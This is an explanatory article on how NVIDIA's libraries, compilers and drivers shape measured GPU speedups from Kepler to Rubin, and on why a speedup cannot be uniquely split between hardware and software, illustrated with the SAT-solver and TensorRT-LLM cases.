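# Vendor software, chip generations and the measurement of computing progress

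## How a new chip's speed depends on its vendor's software

The specialized processors most widely used to train and run AI models are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. About every two years, NVIDIA brings out a new chip generation, a family of chips that share one architecture. Recent generations are Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). NVIDIA releases each one with new versions of its software, which consists of libraries of ready-made routines, compilers, communication software, and the driver that connects programs to the chip. These layers, plus the framework in which researchers write their models, make up the software stack.

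How fast chips improve matters to anyone who tracks AI progress, since forecasts often start from how much computing power developers will have. Most of the evidence consists of measured speedups, such as a new chip training a model three times as fast as an old one. But each measurement reflects both the chip and its software, and the new chip usually runs newer software than the old one did. Software makes a large difference because the fastest parts of a new chip sit idle until someone, very often NVIDIA, writes code for them.

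### From one line of PyTorch to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. In PyTorch, the most common framework, a researcher multiplies two matrices with one line, `torch.matmul(a, b)`, which doesn't specify a chip. PyTorch checks the matrices' shapes, their number format (how the chip stores and computes each number) and the device that holds them, then calls a library to multiply them.

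On an NVIDIA GPU, the library for matrix multiplication is usually cuBLAS, named after the Basic Linear Algebra Subroutines, an older standard in scientific computing. The library for convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, is usually cuDNN. *Benanza* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 image models running on NVIDIA chips and found that all the major frameworks relied on these two libraries for their common operations. A general matrix multiplication, for example, became a call to a cuBLAS function such as `cublasGemmEx`. Calls to the two libraries, rather than the frameworks' own code, accounted for most of the time the GPU spent computing.

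The library then chooses a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip. cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication, which differ mainly in how they divide the work. Two large matrices do not fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so a kernel divides them into tiles, copies a few into that memory, and multiplies them while fetching the next ones. Larger tiles let the kernel reuse each copied number more often, while smaller tiles spread a small job over more of the chip's processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The best kernel depends on the matrix shapes, the number format and the chip, and the library picks one using a heuristic, a coded rule of thumb.

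A library's heuristics can choose a slower algorithm than necessary. At the time of the Benanza study, cuDNN had eight algorithms for convolutions, and most frameworks used the one its heuristic suggested. Li and colleagues calculated that always using the fastest algorithm instead would give a speedup of up to 1.32 times, averaged over the models.

In a more recent case, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum ran the same cuBLAS file on three GPUs and posted the results as *cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*. On the RTX 5090, a gaming card, the library picked the same small-tile kernel for every batched multiplication, from tiny matrices to very large ones, and the multiply-add units ran at about 40% of capacity. On the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same architecture, the library picked larger tiles as the matrices grew, and the units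 reached 73%. On an H200, a Hopper data-center chip, they reached 82%. This is one person's report, though it includes scripts for repeating the test. If it is right, the library's rule for choosing kernels caused a nearly twofold gap in utilization between two chips of the same architecture.

The compiler is the layer below the library. Engineers write kernels in a language such as CUDA C++, part of NVIDIA's CUDA programming platform, and NVIDIA's compiler, NVCC, translates them into instructions for a particular GPU architecture. NVIDIA identifies each architecture by a version number called its compute capability, such as 9.0 for Hopper or 10.0 for data-center Blackwell. NVIDIA compiles cuBLAS before shipping it. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* divides the stack into the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to build applications, and the driver, which runs them. When the PyTorch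 line executes, the driver loads the chosen kernel onto the GPU and the streaming multiprocessors work through the tiles. If the model spans several GPUs, a communication library, usually NVIDIA's NCCL, moves data between them.

PyTorch can also generate a kernel through Triton, an open-source compiler from OpenAI, instead of using a ready-made one. Either way, the researcher's line of code goes through a lot of software before the chip does the arithmetic, and any of that software can change the speed even when the line stays the same.

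### The cuDNN paper of 2014

This division of labor goes back to the early years of deep learning, when the people who built frameworks wrote their own GPU kernels. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), most of them at NVIDIA, introduced a library to do this work. Their stated reason was that chips kept changing: "As parallel architectures evolve, kernels must be reoptimized." Good kernels depended on careful scheduling of data movement, where data sat in on-chip memory, and other details particular to each processor, so every framework had to repeat the work for every new chip. A library could do it once for all of them, and NVIDIA knew its own processors best.

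A programmer can compute a convolution directly, but that requires writing and maintaining many specialized kernels for different filter sizes and image shapes. cuDNN instead turned each convolution into a matrix multiplication, for which NVIDIA already had a fast routine. The usual way of doing this copies the image data many times into one huge matrix. cuDNN built that matrix piece by piece in on-chip memory, so it never took up space in the GPU's main memory. cuDNN relied on matrix multiplication partly because this would make it easier to port to future architectures.

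The main test used Caffe, a popular framework at the time, on a Tesla K40 from the Kepler generation. Training ran 1.36 times as fast overall with cuDNN switched on. The forward pass ran 1.45 times as fast and the backward pass 1.30 times as fast, while the step that updates the weights ran no faster. The paper calls the overall result a 36% improvement, which corresponds to a 26% reduction in training time. The chip and the model stayed the same, and the user only had to set one flag at installation.

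### Peak throughput, delivered throughput and utilization

A datasheet gives a chip's peak throughput, the most operations per second it can do in a given number format. Real workloads get less, because the arithmetic units wait for data, for other chips, or for the next kernel to start. Delivered throughput is the useful work per second that somebody measures on a real workload, and utilization is the ratio of the two:

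$$\text{delivered throughput} = \text{peak throughput} \times \text{utilization}$$

For whole models the usual measure is model FLOP utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is one floating-point operation). If a model needs $C$ operations per token, a chip processes $r$ tokens per second, and the chip's peak is $P$, then

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{C \times r}{P}$$

Only the operations that the model needs count here, so a kernel that repeats work gets no credit for being busy.

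Suppose an old chip has a peak of 100 trillion operations per second and mature software that reaches 50% utilization, so it delivers 50 trillion. Its successor has a peak of 200 trillion, but in the first months its kernels reach only 30% utilization, so it delivers 60 trillion and appears 1.2 times as fast. A year later, better kernels raise utilization to 50%. The new chip's peak on the datasheet is unchanged, but it now delivers 100 trillion and appears twice as fast as the old chip. Both 1.2 and 2.0 are valid values of the generation ratio, which is the delivered throughput of a newer chip divided by that of an older one, each with the software it ran in the test.

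In the cuDNN paper, Chetlur and colleagues ran five convolution layers on the Kepler K40 and on a GTX 980 from the next generation, Maxwell. Peak throughput rose 15%, from 4.29 to 4.95 trillion operations per second, while delivered throughput rose by between 47% and 85%, depending on the layer. On the second layer, delivered throughput rose from 1.52 to 2.49 trillion, a factor of 1.64, which is the product of 1.15 from the higher peak and 1.42 from higher utilization. The published numbers don't show how much of the 1.42 came from software. Maxwell may have been an easier chip to keep busy, or NVIDIA may have tuned its kernels better for it.

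A chip has a separate peak throughput for each number format, and formats with fewer bits usually have higher peaks. A peak figure may also assume sparsity, which means the chip skips numbers that are zero but the datasheet still counts them as work done. NVIDIA gives Rubin's peak as 50 petaflops (50 thousand trillion operations per second) in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, and another version of the same post adds the word "sparse". A program with no zeros to skip will fall short of a sparse peak however good its kernels are, so dividing its speed by that peak makes the software look worse than it is.

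### New matrix instructions

The table lists the main additions in each generation. "FP" stands for floating point and "INT" for integer, and the digits give the number of bits.

| Generation | Year | Compute capability | Main new instruction | New number format for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | 2012 | 3.x | Warp shuffle, which lets threads swap values directly | None (FP32) |
| Maxwell | 2014 | 5.x | No major one for AI | None (FP32) |
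| Pascal | 2016 | 6.x | Paired 16-bit multiply-add | FP16 |
| Volta | 2017 | 7.0 | First matrix instruction (`wmma`) | FP16 inputs with FP32 sums |
| Turing | 2018 | 7.5 | Integer matrix instructions | INT8, INT4 |
| Ampere | 2020 | 8.0 | Larger matrix instructions (`mma`), asynchronous copy | BF16, TF32 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 9.0 | `wgmma`, plus a bulk data mover (TMA) | FP8 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 10.0 | `tcgen05.mma` | NVFP4, MXFP8 and other block-scaled formats |
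| Rubin | 2026 | 10.7 | Longer `tcgen05.mma`, with a lookup-table mode | 3-bit lookup weights, TI16 |

Up to Pascal, a kernel multiplied matrices with ordinary multiply-add instructions, which handle one or two pairs of numbers per thread at a time. Volta added Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole small matrices in one instruction. An older kernel compiled for Volta still gave correct answers, but it did not use the Tensor Cores, which provided nearly all of Volta's extra speed for AI.

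The move from Hopper to Blackwell was more disruptive. Hopper's `wgmma` instruction makes 128 threads cooperate on a multiplication and leaves the result in their registers. On Blackwell, a single thread starts the multiplication with `tcgen05.mma`, and the result goes to a new on-chip store called Tensor Memory. A kernel's organization depends on details like these. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say that Hopper's `wgmma` kernels do not run on Blackwell and that engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. So comparing Hopper and Blackwell with each chip's best kernels always means running different programs on the two chips.

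Rubin runs Blackwell's kernels from all the important kernel libraries, so Ibarra and colleagues expect a much smoother start. Engineers still have to retune or rewrite them for top speed, partly because of the length of the matrix instruction. To compute one tile of the output, a kernel steps along the dimension that the two input matrices share, called K, multiplying a slice at each step and adding up the results. Rubin's Tensor Cores process twice as much of K per clock cycle as Blackwell's, and in NVIDIA's illustration a multiplication that takes four steps on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. A reused Blackwell kernel still contains the shorter steps, so it presumably gets only part of the benefit.

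The software for some features takes much longer to arrive. Rubin can drop two of every four intermediate values in a model's attention layers (the layers that relate each token to the others) and do the next multiplication twice as fast. In July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues knew of no tuned kernels for this feature, and the cloud company CoreWeave did not appear to have used it in its early Rubin tests. Ampere offered the same feature for a model's weights, but by their account nobody used it, because it required pruning and retraining the model. A feature that doubles a number on the datasheet can therefore go years without speeding up any workload that people run.

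They also expect the generation after Rubin, Feynman, to need another large round of kernel rewriting, much like the move from Hopper to Blackwell.

NVIDIA is trying to make these transitions easier. CUDA 13.1 introduced CUDA Tile, which insideHPC's *NVIDIA Introduces CUDA 13.1 with CUDA Tile* describes as a virtual instruction set. Programmers describe operations on tiles without having to handle the details of the Tensor Cores. NVIDIA extended it to C++ in May 2026 and added support for Hopper. If this works well, programmers outside NVIDIA will have to rewrite far fewer kernels. But the work would shift to NVIDIA, whose compiler has to map tiles onto each generation's instructions, so the speed of a program on a new chip would depend even more on the vendor.

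### New number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, some exponent bits that set its range and some mantissa bits that set its precision. FP32 has a wide range and high precision, while BF16 has the same range but is less precise. A four-bit format has very little of either. The FP4 format on Blackwell can store only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

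Numbers in a neural network do not fit neatly into the range of a 4-bit format, so these formats need scale factors. In NVFP4, every block of 16 numbers shares one. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, software can set the scale to 0.005, so that 0.03 becomes 6. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and is later converted back to 0.010. A further scale factor applies to the whole matrix. The Tensor Core applies the block scales during the multiplication, but software has to compute them and store them in the memory layout the chip requires. Software also has to determine which layers of the model should stay at higher precision because they can't tolerate the rounding. Engineers call the full set of choices a recipe.

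Library support for a chip's number formats and recipes for training with them can arrive at different times. When CUDA 12.8 came out, NVIDIA reported that it added functions to cuBLAS for 4-bit and 8-bit block-scaled multiplication, only for Blackwell and later chips. A recipe for running attention in MXFP8, an 8-bit block-scaled format, came much later. In its account of the June 2026 MLPerf Training benchmark round, NVIDIA explains that training for mixture-of-experts models (large models that send each token through only a few of their parts) had traditionally kept attention at 16 bits. For this round, its engineers developed an 8-bit version that did not hurt model quality and released the kernel through cuDNN. Blackwell's Tensor Cores had supported the format from the start, but NVIDIA had lacked a recipe for using it in attention.

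Much of the work is checking for wrong numbers, because mistakes in scaling produce them without an error message. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2*, an earlier update had introduced a bug that could make cuBLAS ignore the matrix-wide scale factor in NVFP4 multiplications. A speed test run with the earlier update might have looked normal.

Rubin adds a format that depends even more on software. It stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share one table. The table takes 64 bits, so the format uses $3 + 64/512 = 3.125$ bits per weight. The eight values can be set to match where the weights cluster, which might make the format more accurate for its size than FP4. But it might not be, because one table has to fit 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale every 16. Ibarra and colleagues think the outcome will depend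 on the algorithm that fits the tables, the calibration data, and how much of the model stays at higher precision, none of which is part of the chip.

Software can also use a fast number format to emulate a slow one. Scientific programs often need 64-bit precision (FP64), for which recent NVIDIA chips have comparatively little hardware. cuBLAS can split each 64-bit number into integer pieces, multiply the pieces on the Tensor Cores, and recombine the results at full precision. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*, a Russian report on the release, puts the speedup over the FP64 hardware on one Blackwell server card at 10 times for the smallest matrices and 23 times for the largest. Dividing the emulated throughput by the card's FP64 peak gives a utilization far above 100%. For Rubin, hardware designers added a 12-bit integer format, TI16, to speed up this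 library algorithm.

### Data layout and memory movement

A kernel can use the right instruction in the right format and still run slowly if the data is in the wrong order in memory. A batch of images has four dimensions: the number of images, height, width, and channels (such as red, green and blue). On Volta, for example, Tensor Cores ran best when the channels of each pixel were stored side by side, but the frameworks of the time stored all the values of one channel together. So cuDNN rearranged the data before each convolution and put it back afterwards. NVIDIA's *Volta Tensor Core GPU Achieves New AI Performance Milestones* explains that the convolutions had become so fast that this rearranging took up a noticeable share of the running time.

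NVIDIA's engineers avoided reordering the data between layers by keeping it in the new order throughout the model, which required new versions of all the other layers, both in cuDNN and in a framework called MXNet. They then ran into Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a job makes the remaining parts take up more of the total time. On Volta, the simple layers between convolutions, which mostly move data to and from memory, had become a bottleneck. The engineers fused neighboring layers into single kernels so that the data stayed on the chip. Their best standalone code trained the ResNet-50 image model at 1,360 images per second on one V100, the Volta data-center chip, while the version they had integrated into MXNet reached 1,075. A user with the same chip and a standard framework therefore got about a fifth less speed than NVIDIA had already shown to be possible.

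Later generations have changed both where data is stored and how it moves. Since Hopper, NVIDIA's chips have had a Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) that copies blocks of data while the Tensor Cores compute, but kernels must use it explicitly. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*, NVIDIA's announcement of a mid-2026 release, describes a new Blackwell version of a common routine that computes running totals. Blackwell had already been on the market for well over a year when the new version used the TMA to raise the routine's use of memory bandwidth from about 50% to as much as 92%.

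A reused kernel benefits from several of Rubin's other changes only if somebody edits it. Each multiprocessor has up to 328 KiB of shared memory, but a program is limited to Blackwell's 228 KiB unless it selects the larger mode. In mixture-of-experts models, a Blackwell kernel must rewrite a small descriptor in memory each time it switches to another expert's weights. On Rubin, a kernel can pass the new address with the copy instruction, which avoids the rewrite and the wait that follows. CUDA now also lets programs divide a GPU into regions so that work stays close to its data. By default, the regions get equal numbers of multiprocessors and any surplus ones are left out, but NVIDIA (2026) added a flag in CUDA 13.5 that includes them.

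### Minimum versions and dropped support

New chips need new software just to run properly. CUDA 12.8 added support for Blackwell. CUDA 13.4 previewed what NVIDIA called functional support for Rubin, so that developers could start porting their programs. General availability followed with CUDA 13.5 on November 4, 2026. That release also retuned the cuBLAS heuristics and kernels for low-precision multiplication on Rubin, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布 CUDA Toolkit 13.5*, a Chinese news report. Functional support means that code works but guarantees little about its speed, so a team that tested a Rubin system in August and again in December would probably have measured different speeds.

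Each toolkit also requires a minimum driver version, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.3*. This requirement can delay an upgrade by months in a shared data center, because the operator may have to update the driver on every machine.

Vendors also end software support for old chips. Softpedia's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit Changelog* records that the CUDA 12 libraries dropped the last Kepler chips. CUDA 13.0 then ended compilation for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. Library support for the three was to end at the same time, according to release notes quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*. Programs that owners have already built continue to run, and NVIDIA advises them to stay on toolkit 12.9 and on driver branch 580, which it plans to support until 2028. But these chips get no new optimizations from NVIDIA, so their measured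 speed stays more or less at its 2025 level, while that of newer chips can keep rising.

When a vendor's libraries stop supporting older chips, the frameworks that depend on them do too. In 2025 PyTorch removed support for the Maxwell and Pascal generations from its CUDA 12.8 builds, according to its *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*. It removed Volta from those builds in release 2.11. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that newer versions of cuDNN had dropped Volta, so keeping it would have held all users on an old version.

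| CUDA version of the build | Oldest generation | Newest generation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | Maxwell | Hopper |
| 12.8 | Turing | Blackwell |
| 13.0 | Turing | Blackwell |

No build in the table covers both Volta and Blackwell. To compare the two on identical software, a researcher has to use an older release, which lacks later work on Blackwell, or compile PyTorch from source against old libraries. Most people who download the standard package will therefore run different software on each chip.

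### What is open and what is closed

In principle, outsiders could undo some of this coupling. If an optimization written for Blackwell would also help Hopper, someone with access to the source code could port it back, which would make a comparison of the two chips fairer.

Much of the upper stack is open source, including PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, a popular program for running language models. NVIDIA contributed Rubin support to all three in 2026. It also publishes the source of NCCL, its Transformer Engine library for low-precision training, and CUTLASS, a collection of building blocks for matrix kernels. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has released its own fast kernels, DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. The part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the Linux kernel is also open source.

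NVIDIA still ships the core of cuBLAS, most of cuDNN, the part of the driver that applications call, and the last stage of the compiler as proprietary binaries. That compiler stage turns an intermediate code called PTX into the chip's own instructions. Outsiders can time and profile these binaries, as the RTX 5090 owner did, but they cannot read or correct the selection rule, or move a tuned cuBLAS kernel to an older chip. They can only write a competing kernel from scratch.

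Dependence on NVIDIA's software probably matters less than it used to for large AI developers, which have engineers who can build on the open CUTLASS collection. By NVIDIA's figures, CUTLASS kernels reached up to 98% of peak performance on Blackwell as early as CUDA 12.8. For everyone else, `torch.matmul` still uses cuBLAS by default. Even an entirely open kernel normally passes through NVIDIA's closed compiler, whose settings can affect the kernel's speed. In May 2026 NVIDIA released a tool that tunes those settings for a given kernel, and reports gains of up to 15% on matrix multiplication and attention.

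## Why a speedup has no single split between hardware and software

Suppose a new chip with new software runs a model twice as fast as an old chip with old software. To find out how much of that gain came from the chip, a researcher also has to run the old software on the new chip and the new software on the old chip. The four results form a two-by-two table of delivered throughput, $T$. The first digit after $T$ stands for the chip and the second for the software, with 0 for old and 1 for new.

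| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | $T_{00}$ | $T_{01}$ |
| New chip | $T_{10}$ | $T_{11}$ |

In the earlier example, an old chip delivers 50 trillion operations per second, and its successor delivers 60 trillion at first and 100 trillion with better kernels. If those kernels use instructions that the old chip lacks, the old chip stays at 50 trillion with the new software.

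The split depends on whether the researcher changes the chip or the software first. If the chip changes first, throughput rises from 50 to 60, and then to 100 with the new software, so the chip contributes a factor of 1.2 and the software a factor of 1.67. If the software changes first, throughput stays at 50 and then doubles to 100 with the new chip, so the chip contributes the entire speedup. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

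### Hardware effect, software effect and interaction

Speedups multiply, so they are easiest to split in logarithms, which turn products into sums. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that NVIDIA's V100 was about twice as fast as the P100 at its launch in 2017 and four times as fast two years later, after a lot of software tuning. The article attributes half of this gain to hardware and half to software, which is correct in logarithms because each contributed a factor of 2. Subtraction would attribute only a third of the gain to the chip, because the chip raised the speed from 1 to 2 and the software raised it from 2 to 4.

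The hardware effect $H$ and the software effect $S$ each measure what one factor does while the other is still old:

$$H = \ln\frac{T_{10}}{T_{00}}, \qquad S = \ln\frac{T_{01}}{T_{00}}$$

The total is $G = \ln(T_{11}/T_{00})$, the logarithm of the generation ratio. The interaction $I$ is the part of the total that appears only when the new chip and the new software are used together:

$$I = G - H - S = \ln\frac{T_{11}\,T_{00}}{T_{10}\,T_{01}}$$

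Whichever factor changes last gets the whole interaction, $I$. The chip gets $H$ and the software $S + I$ if the chip changes first, while the chip gets $H + I$ and the software $S$ if the software changes first. The two orders give the same split only if $I = 0$, meaning that the new chip is faster by the same factor whichever software it runs. In the example, the hardware share of the total is 26% if the chip changes first and 100% if it changes last.

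The interaction can also be negative. If new software removes a delay that the new chip would have shortened anyway, the software helps the old chip more than the new one.

Analysts sometimes assume, without saying so, that hardware and software gains don't interact. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study of linear-programming solvers by Koch and colleagues. Over about 20 years, better algorithms made the solvers 9 times as fast and better hardware contributed a factor of 20, for a total speedup of 180 times. Multiplying these factors is valid only if new hardware speeds up the new algorithms by the same factor as the old ones.

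### A case with all four measurements

Few researchers test every combination of old and new hardware and software. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did so for programs that solve satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran six solvers, three released between 1996 and 2003 and three between 2016 and 2019, on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

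| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 26.3% | 46.8% |
| 2019 computer | 40.0% | 95.5% |

The same formulas apply to the number of problems solved, even though it isn't a speed. Hardware accounts for about 32% of the logarithmic gain if the computer changes first and 55% if it changes last. So a person could cite the same experiment to report that hardware contributed well under half of the progress, or more than half.

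Programs also differed widely in how much they gained from new hardware, which the averages don't show. Moving to the new computer raised the number of problems solved from 37 to 93 for the old solver siege, but only from 73 to 76 for Grasp, another old solver. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspected strong tuning toward modern hardware, among other things. If so, software and hardware interact here in the same way as when a kernel is written for one chip generation.

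Even here, the old solvers relied on some newer software. Fichte and colleagues used recent operating systems on both computers and compiled old solvers with a modern compiler where they had the source code. They had to leave out one old solver, BerkMin, because its binary would not run on a recent version of Linux.

### The average over both orders

The most common compromise is to average the two paths, which gives each factor half of the interaction:

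$$\phi_H = H + \frac{I}{2}, \qquad \phi_S = S + \frac{I}{2}$$

This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. With more than two factors, it averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. The hardware and software shares always add up to the total. The average hardware share is 44% for the satisfiability experiment and 63% for the two imaginary chips.

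Other fields use the same average for the same reason. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to bank forecasts. Changing the inputs one at a time explains the whole gap between two runs, but how the interaction is divided among the inputs depends on the order of the changes. In medical statistics, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses it because the effect of switching one part of a disease process depends on the state of the other parts.

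The average removes the dependence on order by giving every order the same weight. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out that Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard" of how the players are organized. For chips, people do know something about the organization, because NVIDIA designs the chip and then its engineers tune kernels for it, often for years. The four measurements don't determine how much weight each order should get. An analyst could reasonably give more weight to the path on which the chip changes first, because it matches what happened. Another could give more weight to the other path, because the tuned kernels would have had no purpose without the chip.

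The result also depends on how many factors the analyst counts. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains that an interaction among several factors is divided equally among them. Suppose a new chip is 4 times as fast with the old software and 8 times as fast with the new software, which doesn't speed up the old chip. With two factors, hardware gets 83% of the total. Now suppose the new software is a scheduler and a set of kernels, and the extra doubling needs both of them plus the new chip. If the analyst counts the scheduler and the kernels separately, the doubling is split three ways instead of two, and the hardware share falls to 78% even though the measurements are the same.

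Separating more factors also takes more tests, because each factor doubles the number of combinations. In the medical example, seven groups of transitions required 128 combinations, which a statistical model can calculate. An engineer separating the effects of a chip, a driver, a library, a compiler and a framework would need to test 32 configurations, many of which won't run.

### Why one cell is usually missing

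For GPUs, it is often impossible to measure the new chip with the old software, because the software predates the chip and cannot run on it. CUDA versions before 12.8, for example, cannot run on Blackwell. The "old software" in a comparison is therefore often the first version that supported the new chip, and that version already includes some work for that chip.

The cell for the old chip with new software may be impossible to measure because the new version has dropped the old chip, as recent PyTorch builds have dropped Volta. More often the software runs, but its developers spent their time on the new chip. The cell then has at least two possible values, one for the software as shipped and a higher one for what it could do if tuned for the old chip. Fichte and colleagues considered inviting others to repeat their experiment but decided against it, partly because developers of modern solvers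 would probably start optimizing for the old hardware, which would distort the comparison.

These gaps matter a lot for the Shapley value. Subtracting one share from the other gives

$$\phi_H - \phi_S = H - S = \ln\frac{T_{10}}{T_{01}}$$

Whether hardware or software gets the larger share therefore depends entirely on the two mixed cells, which a comparison of a new system with an old one does not include.

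### TensorRT-LLM on the A100 and H100

In 2023 NVIDIA released TensorRT-LLM, a library for running large language models. NVIDIA (2023) measured how fast its GPUs summarized news articles with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was about 4 times as fast as the A100, the data-center chip of the Ampere generation. With TensorRT-LLM, the H100 was about 8 times as fast as the A100.

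NVIDIA did not publish a bar for the A100 with TensorRT-LLM, although the library supported Ampere, the A100's architecture. CRN's *Nvidia Says New Software Will Double LLM Inference Speed On H100 GPU* reported that Ian Buck, an NVIDIA executive, said at the time that the library would benefit other data-center GPUs besides Hopper. So NVIDIA could have measured that combination. The next table shows how the hardware share of the speedup would change with the result, if the first two bars differed only in the chip.

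| A100 with new software | Interaction, as a factor | Hardware share, chip changed first | Hardware share, software changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A value of 1 would mean that TensorRT-LLM did not speed up the A100. A value of 2 would mean that it doubled the speed of both chips, so there would be no interaction between hardware and software. Above 2, the software would have sped up the A100 more than the newer chip, and the average hardware share would fall below 67%.

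The way TensorRT-LLM works suggests a value well above 1. One of its main features is in-flight batching. A GPU generates text for many requests at once, and with ordinary batching it can't start new requests until the longest answer in the group is finished. In-flight batching replaces each finished request with a new one right away. NVIDIA credited this technique and better kernels with at least doubling the H100's throughput on realistic requests. The scheduling idea isn't specific to Hopper, so it should have helped the A100 too.

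Later tests allow a rough estimate of the missing cell, which is $8/k$ if the H100 is $k$ times as fast as the A100 when both run TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA's table for version 0.17 of the library lists the H100 at 3.9 to 4.4 times the A100 on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size to GPT-J. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA figure of up to 4.6 on Llama 2 13B for the much earlier version 0.5.0. These ratios put the missing cell between about 1.7 and 2.1 and the average hardware share between 66% and 70%. The models and tests differ from the GPT-J comparison, so this is only a plausible range, but it makes a missing cell near 1 look unlikely.

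Relative to an A100 without TensorRT-LLM, the H100 ran the larger Llama 2 70B 2.6 times as fast without the software and 4.6 times as fast with it, by The Next Platform's reading of NVIDIA's chart. Changing the chip first gives hardware 63% of the total speedup. Averaged over both orders, hardware's share would be 81%, 68% or 59% if the missing cell, the A100's speedup from TensorRT-LLM, were 1, 1.5 or 2. In the table for version 0.17, the H100 is 3.1 to 4.3 times as fast as the A100 on Llama 3.1 70B, which would put the missing cell between 1.1 and 1.5. The new software may well have helped the H100 more than the A100 on this model. Uneven tuning could be one reason, since the table's notes mention a more efficient fused kernel for Llama models that existed only for FP8 on Hopper.

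The shares also depend on the software version and the test. In a later round of the MLPerf Inference benchmark, NVIDIA reported that TensorRT-LLM had nearly tripled the H100's performance on GPT-J. If it had tripled the speed in the 2023 comparison, the total speedup would have been 12-fold, and the hardware share, with the chip changed first, would have been 56% instead of 67%.

### Number formats and execution modes in the baseline

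NVIDIA attributes the factor of 4 to the H100 "alone", but the captions show that the first two bars differ in more than the chip. The A100 ran in FP16 and the H100 in FP8. The A100 also used PyTorch's eager mode, which runs each operation as the program reaches it, without first combining operations into larger kernels. The caption for the middle bar, the H100, gives only the chip and the format. The Next Platform thought both chips were running plain TensorRT, NVIDIA's older inference software, but this conflicts with the A100's caption. If the H100 was running better software than the A100, part of the factor of 4 came from software.

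FP8 is harder to classify. The A100's Tensor Cores have no FP8 mode, so an analyst can call the format a hardware improvement. But like any low-precision format, it needs software support to speed up a model. It also changes the arithmetic, which is why *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticizes accounts of peak throughput that mix formats from FP16 down to FP4.

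Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, reported in *Unlocking the full power of NVIDIA H100 GPUs for ML inference* that the H100 had two to three times the A100's throughput when both ran Mistral 7B in FP16 with NVIDIA's optimized software. If the H100's advantage on GPT-J was also 2 to 3 at equal precision, the chip without FP8 accounts for 33% to 53% of the total factor of 8. The hardware share is 67% if FP8 and everything else in the first step count as hardware. An analyst's choice to count FP8 as hardware or software can therefore change the hardware share as much as the missing cell does.

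Singh and colleagues at Dell attribute roughly a factor of 2 of the 4.6-fold speedup on Llama 2 13B to the new hardware generation, and the rest to FP8 and in-flight batching. This split shows how easily hardware and software effects get mixed up. Both chips ran the same version of TensorRT-LLM, so in-flight batching probably doesn't explain much of the difference between them, and FP8 arithmetic is a feature of the newer chip. In the two-by-two table, the whole factor of 4.6 would count as the hardware effect with new software.

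A better design would vary the chip, the software and the number format separately, which gives eight combinations. Two of them pair the A100 with FP8 arithmetic, which that chip does not support natively. Testing both chips in FP16 avoids the problem but leaves out native FP8 support, one of the H100's main improvements.

### Whether to divide the speedup at all

*Performance Emerges from the Hardware × Software Stack* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy TechnoLynx, argues that throughput results from the chip, the software and the workload together, so it makes no sense to credit a GPU with 70% of the performance and PyTorch with 30%. TechnoLynx has its own whole-stack benchmark to promote, but the mechanism it describes is real. Singh and colleagues give an example. Storing a model's weights in fewer bits can increase its throughput twofold or more if the chip has units for that format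 and the compiler produces efficient kernels for it. On a chip without such units, the runtime converts the numbers back to a larger format, and most of the gain disappears.

This is a good argument against quoting a single share when the interaction is large, but it doesn't rule out a unique split in every case. If the new software speeds up both chips by the same factor, the two paths agree and the split in logarithms is unique. The size of the interaction has to be measured case by case, and for GPT-J in 2023 it may have been close to zero. Fichte and colleagues accept that hardware and algorithms can't be separated entirely, but they think a careful experiment still supports some conclusions about each.

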